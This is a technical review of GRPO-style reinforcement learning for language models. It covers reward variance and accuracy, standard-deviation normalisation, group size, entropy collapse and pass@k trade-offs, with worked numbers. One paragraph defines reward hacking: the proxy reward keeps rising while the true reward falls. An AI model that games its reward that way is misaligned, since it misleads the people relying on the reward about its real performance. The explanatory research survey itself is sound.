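To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward because human judgements would have been too expensive. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from Pythia and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt, so the sixth model was perfectly accurate but had low variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale and trained Pythia with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares completions to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of their rewards.

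The five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked only 59–66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. The perfectly accurate reward model had a variance of 0.111 and raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.256. This advantage faded in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

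They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, in several versions. The table gives each predictor's correlation with the increase in reward after one epoch, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The predictor in the last column is the average of variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance and the training reward | Variance and the true reward | Variance plus accuracy and the true reward |
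|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance predicted the increase in the training reward well, but in three of the four experiments it predicted the increase in the true reward only weakly. Each correlation was calculated from about six reward models, so the exact values mean little. Razin and colleagues attribute the low values in the last row to the fact that most of the reward models in that experiment had similar variances.

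A second set of experiments used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train Pythia and Llama-3.2 language models with up to about 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B's rewards had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest increase in true reward.

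Razin and colleagues repeated this second comparison with GRPO, but not the experiment with the shrunken rewards. That experiment would probably come out differently with GRPO, because shrinking all the rewards for a prompt by the same factor also shrinks their standard deviation by that factor, and dividing by the standard deviation almost completely cancels the change. The slow improvement with a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore strong evidence about methods that use raw rewards, but weaker evidence about standard GRPO.

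### Why variance alone is not enough

A reward chosen at random for each completion can have high variance, yet training on it has no systematic tendency to improve the answers. The Price equation shows what else is needed if the true reward, rather than the reward used in training, is the trait. Call the reward used in training the proxy. Under the replicator equation with raw rewards,

rate of change in true reward = Cov(proxy, true) = ρ × σ_proxy × σ_true

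Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over the policy's current completions, and the σ's are their standard deviations. The true reward can therefore improve slowly either because the reward model gives the completions similar scores or because its scores correlate only weakly with the true reward. If the correlation is negative, a larger spread in the scores makes the true reward fall faster.

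Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. One proxy has a correlation (ρ) of 1 with the true reward and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true reward improves at a rate of 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Another has a correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the rate is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, twice the first rate despite the lower correlation. If GRPO's division removes σ_proxy, the rates become ρ × σ_true, or 0.5 and 0.2, and the more accurate proxy gives faster improvement.

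Baez proved that under the replicator equation, the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the distribution changes, using the distance measure of the natural gradient. This holds even when mean fitness isn't rising. A proxy with more variance therefore moves the policy faster, but the true reward gained per unit of distance is ρ × σ_true, regardless of the proxy's variance. This fits another finding by Razin and colleagues, that policies trained with accurate reward models typically stayed closer to the initial policy at a given level of true reward.

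Correlation in this formula differs from ranking accuracy, and both can change during training. As the policy changes, it may produce completions that the proxy overrates, and the correlation can fall below zero. This is one way to describe *reward hacking*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Simply inflating the rewards doesn't help much. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't change the overall pattern, and they warn that it amplifies the noise in the gradient. Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, instead spread the rewards apart while preserving their mean and order.

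### When a less accurate reward is better

Members of the same research group later found that high initial variance can even lead to a stall in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a policy with a rare excellent answer worth 1, a more common mediocre answer worth 0.8 and many bad answers worth −1. The ordinary gradient favours common answers, so probability first collects on the mediocre one, and the excellent answer becomes rarer. Once nearly every completion is the mediocre answer, reward variance is close to zero and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer starts out rare enough. This wouldn't happen under the replicator equation, because the excellent answer's reward is always above average and so its probability always grows.

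If the mediocre answer is wrongly scored at −1, the policy no longer moves towards it first. Suppose the excellent answer starts with a probability of 1% and the mediocre one with 10%. The scoring error cuts the initial reward variance from 0.32 to 0.04, but the policy reaches the excellent answer sooner. Initial variance predicts how fast the reward improves early on, and under the correct scoring that early improvement comes from moving towards the mediocre answer.

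The same problem can arise with partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both.

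The covariance formula offers a possible explanation. Suppose a model satisfies the easy constraint 60% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. Partial credit then has a variance of 0.065, compared with 0.012 for the all-or-nothing reward. But its covariance with full success is lower, at 0.008 compared with 0.012, because most of its variance comes from the easy constraint. All-or-nothing rewards also have a weakness, since a small group will seldom contain a full success. Shang and colleagues also found cases in which partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

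They then tried to build these effects into a better measure of reward models. Their "harm-aware" accuracy does not count a ranking error if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the policy's average, since training will usually make such answers rarer. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

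## Dividing by the standard deviation, group size and groups without a signal

The powers of σ in the table of update rules apply to very large groups. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick prove an exact formula for the update from a group of any size.

### The identity

Suppose k of the G completions are correct, with at least one correct and one wrong. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is

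σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

A correct completion lies (G − k)/G above the mean, and a wrong one lies k/G below it. Dividing both by σ gives the advantages, which Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, write as

√((G − k)/k) for a correct completion and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong one.

Let s̄₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the correct completions and s̄₋ the average over the wrong ones. The update is the mean of advantage times ∇ log π over the whole group. The k correct completions contribute (k/G) × √((G − k)/k) × s̄₊, which simplifies to σ s̄₊. By the same steps, the wrong ones contribute −σ s̄₋. Adding the two gives

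g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

In the earlier group of eight with three correct completions, 3 × 1.29/8 and 5 × 0.77/8 both come to 0.484, which is σ.

GRPO's update is proportional to σ even after dividing by σ, because the undivided update is proportional to σ². With raw advantages, the correct completions have a total weight of (k/G) × (G − k)/G, which is σ², and so do the wrong ones. If seven of eight completions are wrong, the seven lie close to the mean and have small advantages, while the single correct one has a large advantage. Dividing by the variance would remove both factors of σ, which, according to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, roughly amounts to maximizing the log-odds of success.

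The identity shows that the update as a whole has less weight in a nearly unanimous group than in an evenly split one. The weight is 0.33 when one completion in eight is correct and 0.5 when four are. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, gives the common description that the division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder" than evenly split ones. This is true only of single completions, since the one correct completion in the first group has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct completion in the second.

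Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, had already written GRPO's update in this form. Bay and Yearick mostly add the results they derive from it for small groups. They call σ the length of the update, which is true only if s̄₊ − s̄₋ has the same length in every group. It does in a policy with a single logit, but in a language model correct and wrong answers may differ greatly on one prompt and hardly at all on another. The formula also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Standard GRPO also divides each completion's contribution by its length in tokens, which turns s̄₊ and s̄₋ into weighted averages.

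### GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which omits the division by σ. DAPO (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the division but discards silent groups. Its *dynamic sampling* draws more prompts until every group in the batch has both correct and wrong completions. The table gives the weight on s̄₊ − s̄₋ in a group of eight.

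| Correct completions | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | Replaces the group |

All three methods learn most from evenly split groups. GRPO gives an evenly split group 1.5 times the weight of a group with one correct completion, while Dr. GRPO gives it 2.3 times the weight. Easy and hard prompts therefore have more influence under GRPO than under Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues call a "question-level difficulty bias".

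In large groups, GRPO and Dr. GRPO maximize different objectives. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the average update for a prompt is ∇p, the gradient of its success rate, so Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate over prompts. Dividing changes the update to ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. Statisticians use this transformation because it makes the sampling error of a proportion roughly the same at every value. On the arcsine scale, raising a success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10.

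Going from 90% to 95% also counts for 0.19, so the division favours prompts the model almost always gets right as much as those it almost always gets wrong. A developer who wants to favour only the hard prompts can multiply each update by the group's share of wrong answers. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse this adjustment.

The two objectives can lead to different results when many prompts compete for the same parameters. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* finds no general reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate, and compares the choice to one between two standard classification losses, where the better one depends on the task.

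### Silent groups

If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, all G completions are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a silent group is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group has no signal when its answers are all correct or all wrong. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance of this at G = 8 is about 0.8% for p = 0.5 and 66% for p = 0.05. For p = 0.05, it falls to 44% at G = 16 and 4% at G = 64. Larger groups don't help on a prompt that the policy always or never solves.

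Dynamic sampling doesn't change how an individual group affects the policy. A group without a signal contributes nothing, so replacing it with a group from a fresh prompt makes the expected update longer without changing its direction. A fixed group size biases training towards problems of middling difficulty, because a hard prompt seldom produces a success in such a group. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to DAPO, which discards groups with no successes, but GRPO gets no signal from those groups either. The method in *Reinforce-Ada* draws more completions for harder prompts.

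Results with dynamic sampling are mixed. The DAPO team trained the language model Qwen2.5-32B with groups of 16 answers, adding their techniques to plain GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling came last and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the techniques. The gain might have been different if they had added it earlier. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement once accuracy had peaked, at around step 75, and made each step need more compute. The paper suggests that the filter can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave only worse ones, but this explanation doesn't fit DAPO, which discards whole groups.

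A group without a signal can still change the policy if training includes a KL penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it could not solve. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty acted on the policy, and the responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think this probably happened because shorter responses incur a smaller penalty. The reweighting ratios thus favoured short completions.

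*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tries to recover a signal from groups in which every completion is correct. It adds artificial entries with zero reward, which lowers the mean and gives each real completion a positive advantage. Adding one entry to a group of eight produces an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight produces 0.97. The larger advantages did not improve performance. All the real completions in a group have the same advantage, so the method can make them more likely than completions outside the sample but can't select among them.

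### How large a group needs to be

Small groups also weaken the average update. Once the number of correct completions is fixed, s̄₊ − s̄₋ averages to the contrast D from the earlier derivation, whatever the policy's architecture. The expected update is therefore D times the average value of σ, and in small groups σ is on average smaller than its large-group value, √(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of size G achieves a fraction of the large-group gradient equal to about

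1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

A group therefore needs about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) completions to keep the shortfall below ε, which is their *group-size law*. Under this law, reaching 95% of the large-group gradient takes 10 completions at p = 0.5 and 53 at p = 0.05. The exact numbers are 11 and 69, because the approximation underestimates the effect of silent groups on hard prompts.

| Success rate | Silent groups at G = 8 | Group size for 90% of the gradient | For 95% | For 99% |
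|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

At the common group size of eight, a prompt with a 50% success rate gets 93% of its large-group gradient, while a prompt with a 5% rate gets only 54%. Dr. GRPO avoids this uneven reduction because the average of σ² is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G), so its update in groups of eight is 87.5% of the large-group value at every success rate.

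Dividing by the standard deviation gives hard prompts much less extra weight in small groups than in large ones. In very large groups, a prompt with a 50% success rate has 2.3 times the weight of one with a 5% rate under GRPO and 5.3 times under Dr. GRPO. In groups of eight, the ratio is 3.9 under GRPO and still 5.3 under Dr. GRPO.

The law doesn't show that larger groups justify the extra sampling. Going from 8 to 69 completions on a prompt with a 5% success rate takes almost nine times as much sampling but makes the expected update only 1.8 times as large. Larger groups also make the update less noisy, but a fixed sampling budget then covers fewer prompts. Zhou and colleagues derive a single best group size for a whole run, which depends on the training data and the model's architecture but not on the sampling budget or the number of iterations.

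### Checks against real difficulty data

Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Its compilers recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, solved each problem in 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. From these success rates, the formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would have no signal. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%.

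Bay and Yearick also calculated the share of total update weight that goes to extreme problems, those with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. In large groups, this share rises from 13.9% under Dr. GRPO to 24.7% under GRPO, while the share of problems with rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In groups of eight, the share of extreme problems rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, so the large-group figures overstate the difference for a typical run. All these shares assume that s̄₊ − s̄₋ has the same length for every problem, which nobody has measured on Big-Math.

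The figures for groups of eight come from a simulated training run with 6,000 prompts, with initial success rates drawn from Big-Math. Instead of a language model, the simulation used a single adjustable logit for each prompt to set its probability of success, so learning on one prompt could not affect another. Over 150 steps, the share of silent groups matched the formula almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). This confirms the arithmetic, but the simulation builds in the formula's assumptions, so it can't show that a language model would behave the same way.

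In the same simulation, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may be because Dr. GRPO takes smaller steps on every prompt at equal learning rates, since σ² is never more than half of σ. The simulated version of DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. When a group had no signal, it drew a new group for the same prompt. This helps hard prompts more than the real DAPO does, because the real DAPO moves on to other prompts.

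### Does the division help?

Liu and colleagues argue against dividing by the standard deviation because it changes the objective, whereas subtracting the group mean only rescales an unbiased update. Their experiments are weak evidence on this point, since their method, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing by completion length. Its main reported benefit was shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy, which probably comes from the change to length.

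Noise is a second argument against dividing by the standard deviation. Under its assumptions about reward noise, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the mean squared error of a divided update. All else equal, this limit is inversely proportional to reward variance. The prompts whose advantages GRPO enlarges most, those with the lowest reward variance, then also have the noisiest updates and, in selection terms, the most drift.

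Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the main theoretical case for the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, treating it as a way to choose step sizes. A long step in parameter space is risky where the objective curves sharply, because the gradient soon changes direction. Ge and colleagues prove that near the current policy a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times σ. Steps can therefore safely be longer for prompts with a small σ, and dividing by σ makes them longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and one correct answer per prompt. The result that this makes GRPO converge faster also assumes that prompts don't interfere with one another.

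To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on grade-school problems in groups of eight, with three random seeds. Accuracy on the harder problems reached 87.1% when they divided by each group's standard deviation, 85.3% when they used one standard deviation for the whole batch, and 84.2% without division. All three versions used the learning rate that worked best without division, so the choice of learning rate didn't favour GRPO.

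The advantage disappeared with a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 68% of its training problems at the start. It reached 85.9% with the division and 86.1% without it. Ge and colleagues attribute this to how few unsolved prompts remained and how similar they were. In groups of eight, the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5. AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely cancels any factor common to all prompts. A version of GRPO that chose prompts in proportion to their recent standard deviation did slightly better, at 87.1%, partly because it stopped sampling prompts the model had already solved.

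*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a small difference in the opposite direction. After 80 steps of training a model with about a billion parameters on grade-school problems, Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. This gap is no larger than the variation between seeds. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation thus seems to change results by a few percentage points at most, and whether it helps or hurts may depend on how much the prompts differ in difficulty. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models working on mathematics.

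### When rewards are graded

Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier when rewards can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose a grader gives four completions a score of 0.501 and four a score of 0.499. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 1 and 0.

A breeder who always keeps the taller half of a bed of plants does something similar. The chosen plants have a relative fitness of 2 whether they are 30 cm or 1 mm taller than the others. If the difference is 1 mm, the breeder may be selecting only on measurement error.

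A difference of 0.002 between two scores may reflect only the grader's inconsistency. If the errors are random, they cause drift at full strength. If the grader has a slight systematic bias, for instance toward longer answers, then every group whose answers are equally good selects for length as strongly as other groups select for quality. Without dividing by the standard deviation σ, the advantages would be ±0.001 and would hardly matter. Implementations add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but this only dampens differences that are about as small as the constant.

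Right-or-wrong rewards limit the problem, because σ can't fall below 0.331 in a group of eight that has both right and wrong completions. Adding a small bonus to such a reward removes this lower limit. *EFRame* (2025) describes rewards that combine correctness with length or format. When all the completions in a group are wrong, the bonus alone determines the advantages, and training can strongly favour a wrong answer for being short. Without the bonus, the group would have given no training signal. *EFRame* therefore uses plain binary rewards wherever possible.

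*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examined graded rewards for recommending items. The reward was the share of up to 40 people who had named a recommended item. When the rest of the group matched no one's choice, dividing by the standard deviation gave a completion that matched one person's choice the same advantage as one that matched all 40. One run with Llama-3.2-3B became unstable after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. However, a Qwen3.5-2B model with an added control on length trained normally on the same kind of reward, and dividing by each group's standard deviation improved its results.

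Dividing by the standard deviation can also change where training ends up if a completion's reward depends on the rest of its group, as it does with a bonus for unusual answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that in groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. In larger groups with a diversity bonus, the division shifted the balance of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19. Policies trained from Qwen3.5-9B in groups of four and eight came within 0.01 of the predicted balance.

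## How training uses up variance

Once a prompt's success rate p passes 50%, every further gain lowers its reward variance, p(1 − p), which slows the next gain. Rad and colleagues derive an exact solution for how p changes under GRPO with very large groups, on a prompt with one right and one wrong way to answer. In their solution, (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)) grows at a constant rate. If the policy needs 100 steps to go from 50% to 90%, it needs about 270 more to reach 99% and another 815 to reach 99.9%. Small groups slow learning further at high success rates. At 99%, all the answers are correct in 92% of groups of eight, so these groups have no reward differences to learn from.

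A success rate of exactly zero is also permanent, unless training on other prompts raises it, because the groups contain no success to reinforce. Training therefore tends to sort prompts into solved and unsolved ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the Minerva benchmark before and after reinforcement learning. After training, more problems had an accuracy near 100% and fewer had an accuracy of 10% or 20%, but more also had an accuracy of exactly zero.

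### The breeder's limit

The breeder's four bean plants had a variance in height of 125 square centimetres, but the two tallest, at 60 and 70 cm, have a variance of only 25. If the breeder keeps selecting for many generations, the line usually reaches a *selection limit*, where selection no longer increases height. This happens either because every plant now carries the favourable gene variants or because something counteracts the selection, such as poor fertility in the tallest plants.

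The *Bulmer effect*, named after the geneticist Michael Bulmer, appears within a generation or two. Selected parents resemble one another, so their offspring vary less than the previous generation did, even if the population has lost no gene variants. Most of this drop in variance is temporary. If the breeder stops selecting, reproduction reshuffles genes and restores much of the variance within a few generations.

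In GRPO, a success rate of 100% corresponds closely to the selection limit, and a KL penalty can stop improvement earlier, much as poor fertility does in breeding. The Bulmer effect fits less well. Selection makes the remaining completions more alike in reward, but completions don't mate, so no reshuffling restores the variance when training stops.

Selection can also increase reward variance. Under the replicator equation with raw rewards, the variance changes at the rate p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the success rate. This rate is positive when p is below 50%, so as a policy improves from a success rate of 5% to 50%, its reward variance grows from 0.0475 to 0.25. Genetic variance also grows in a population when a rare favourable gene variant becomes common.

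### Selection, drift and the rich-get-richer effect

Output variance includes much more than differences in reward, and a policy can lose it in three ways. First, selection removes worse answers, which is the purpose of training. In the example with eight equally likely answers, two of them correct, removing the six wrong answers and leaving the two correct ones equally likely lowers the policy's entropy from 2.08 to 0.69 nats.

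Drift removes answers that are as good as those that remain. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers a probability of 25% each and a wrong answer 50%. About four in five groups of eight contain the two correct answers in unequal numbers. The update favours whichever came up more often, and these chance differences accumulate. *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, a paper on genetic algorithms, points out that a finite population without enough mutation eventually converges on a single genome, even with no selection.

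Drift in GRPO happens only when rewards vary, so drift between correct answers nearly stops once the policy reliably solves the prompt. In a biological population, drift would continue until only one type was left.

The *rich-get-richer effect* also removes good answers, but it does so systematically, because the ordinary gradient weights each answer's update by its current probability. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that the log ratio of two correct answers' probabilities grows, on average, in proportion to the gap between those probabilities. The research group Geodesic gives a short proof that the ratio keeps growing as long as some worse answer remains.

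*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) concludes instead that, in its model, GRPO preserves the proportions of correct answers relative to one another, so only drift changes them. The disagreement appears to come from the update rule. This model behaves like the replicator equation, while Lochab and colleagues and Geodesic assume the ordinary gradient with one logit per answer.

### A correct method that becomes rare

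The table shows how training changes the earlier policy, which solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time, solves it with a diagram 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 50%. Training follows the ordinary gradient in very small steps, with no sampling noise, so there is no drift. Dividing by the standard deviation or changing the learning rate would change only how fast the policy moves.

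| Success rate | Algebra | Diagram | Diagram's share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 75% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 14.1% |
| 90% | 81.6% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 95.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The diagram earns full reward throughout, but its probability rises only slightly before falling to about a tenth of its starting value. Under the replicator equation, it would keep its 20% share of the correct answers, and its probability would double to almost 20%.

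Small groups make lost variance hard to recover. At the start, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one solution with a diagram, but when the success rate reaches 99%, only 23% do. Lochab and colleagues put the threshold at about one divided by the group size. An answer with a probability far below that is seldom sampled, and it loses probability whenever training reinforces a competing answer.

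Drift and the rich-get-richer effect also work together. If two correct answers start out equally likely, the exact gradient would keep them equally likely, but chance differences in the first few groups make one more likely, and the gradient then amplifies the difference. In simulations by both Lochab and colleagues and Geodesic, policies that started this way ended up favouring one answer or the other by chance. Geodesic found that runs varied less with larger groups and a lower learning rate.

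All of this assumes a separate logit for each answer. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) studies how the same factor can strengthen a common mediocre answer faster than a rare better one, and warns that its analysis may not hold when answers share parameters. In a language model, reinforcing the algebraic solution could also make the diagram more likely if the two share most of their steps.

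### Entropy as a covariance

Researchers usually track the loss of variety through entropy, and call its rapid fall during training *entropy collapse*. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the change in entropy H for a small step of the ordinary gradient as

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

For the natural gradient, the advantage A replaces πA. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) credits this version to an earlier derivation by another researcher. Both versions are again selection terms with log-probability as the trait. Entropy falls when likely answers tend to have high advantages, and rises when rare ones do.

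Both cases occur in the example with algebra and a diagram. At the start, the most common answer is wrong, the covariance is −0.07, and entropy rises by about 1%. Shortly after algebra becomes more common than the wrong answer, the covariance turns positive, and entropy falls from then on.

Cui and colleagues recorded the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. It stayed mostly positive, was larger on easier prompts, and followed a curve similar to the fall in entropy. A few tokens contributed far more than the rest. At the first step, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65.

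Training does not always reduce entropy. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies language models trained as agents, proves that if all the sampled answers have similar gradients and the wrong ones dominate the update, every sampled answer becomes less likely, including the correct ones. The probability they lose must move to answers outside the sample.

### Does accuracy have to be paid for in entropy?

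Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance. In each run, accuracy R on held-out problems closely followed

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are fitted constants. Here H is the average entropy per token, so exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is effectively choosing among. When entropy reaches zero, the formula predicts a ceiling of b − a. For the Qwen2.5 models, a fit to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve.

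Cui and colleagues describe this as a policy trading entropy for reward. Another reading is that both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve connects them even if gaining reward doesn't require losing entropy. Deliberately changing entropy can distinguish the two readings, and the results mostly count against the idea that a given gain in reward requires a fixed loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between performance and the entropy levels they imposed, and they caution that the curve may not be universal.

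*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that kept entropy near its initial level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training was −0.89 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 0.42 on AIME 2024 and 0.63 on a test of instruction following, so entropy alone is a poor predictor of a model's performance.

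### Better at one attempt, worse at many

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 can therefore rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose training raises one problem's success rate from 20% to 90% and lowers another's from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

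Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
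|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the Omni-MATH test problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same problems, and three showed no loss in pass@256. PPO and RLOO reached 69.2% and REINFORCE++ reached 69.7%, with pass@1 at 27–28%. On MATH500, all six slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256.

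Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably, without giving it new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version trained with GRPO solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a range of LiveCodeBench problems, however, a trained model solved one that its starting model did not. Because a model given many attempts at a mathematics problem can guess the answer by luck, Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23.

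Other researchers have found similar declines. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025), pass@256 averaged over four mathematics benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps, while pass@1 kept rising. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GRPO ended below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Such declines were less common when they trained a reasoning model on harder problems.

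*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports a more favourable result. After GRPO training on mathematics, average pass@64 rose from 68.4% to 74.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, including a rise from 33% to 50% on AIME 2025. Average pass@64 on programming and instruction following fell from 55.3% to 53.2%. This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because their base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to overtake the trained ones. Cui and colleagues accept that there is a ceiling when entropy runs out, but argue that it comes from the loss of entropy, not from an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the runs were short.

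### Why success over many attempts falls

Losing one of two correct methods doesn't lower pass@k on the same problem, because pass@k depends only on the total success rate. With right-or-wrong rewards, a separate logit for each answer and no KL penalty, a GRPO step can't lower that rate, because it raises the logits of sampled correct answers, lowers those of sampled wrong ones and leaves the others unchanged. Yet in the Omni-MATH run, pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%, most likely because updates for some prompts worsened performance on others through shared parameters.

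Nguyen and colleagues measured this interference. To first order, an update on one completion changes the log-probability of another by the learning rate times the advantage times the dot product of the two completions' gradients. As training went on, updates on one problem increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions the base model had found for other problems. Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was associated with a larger drop in pass@128.

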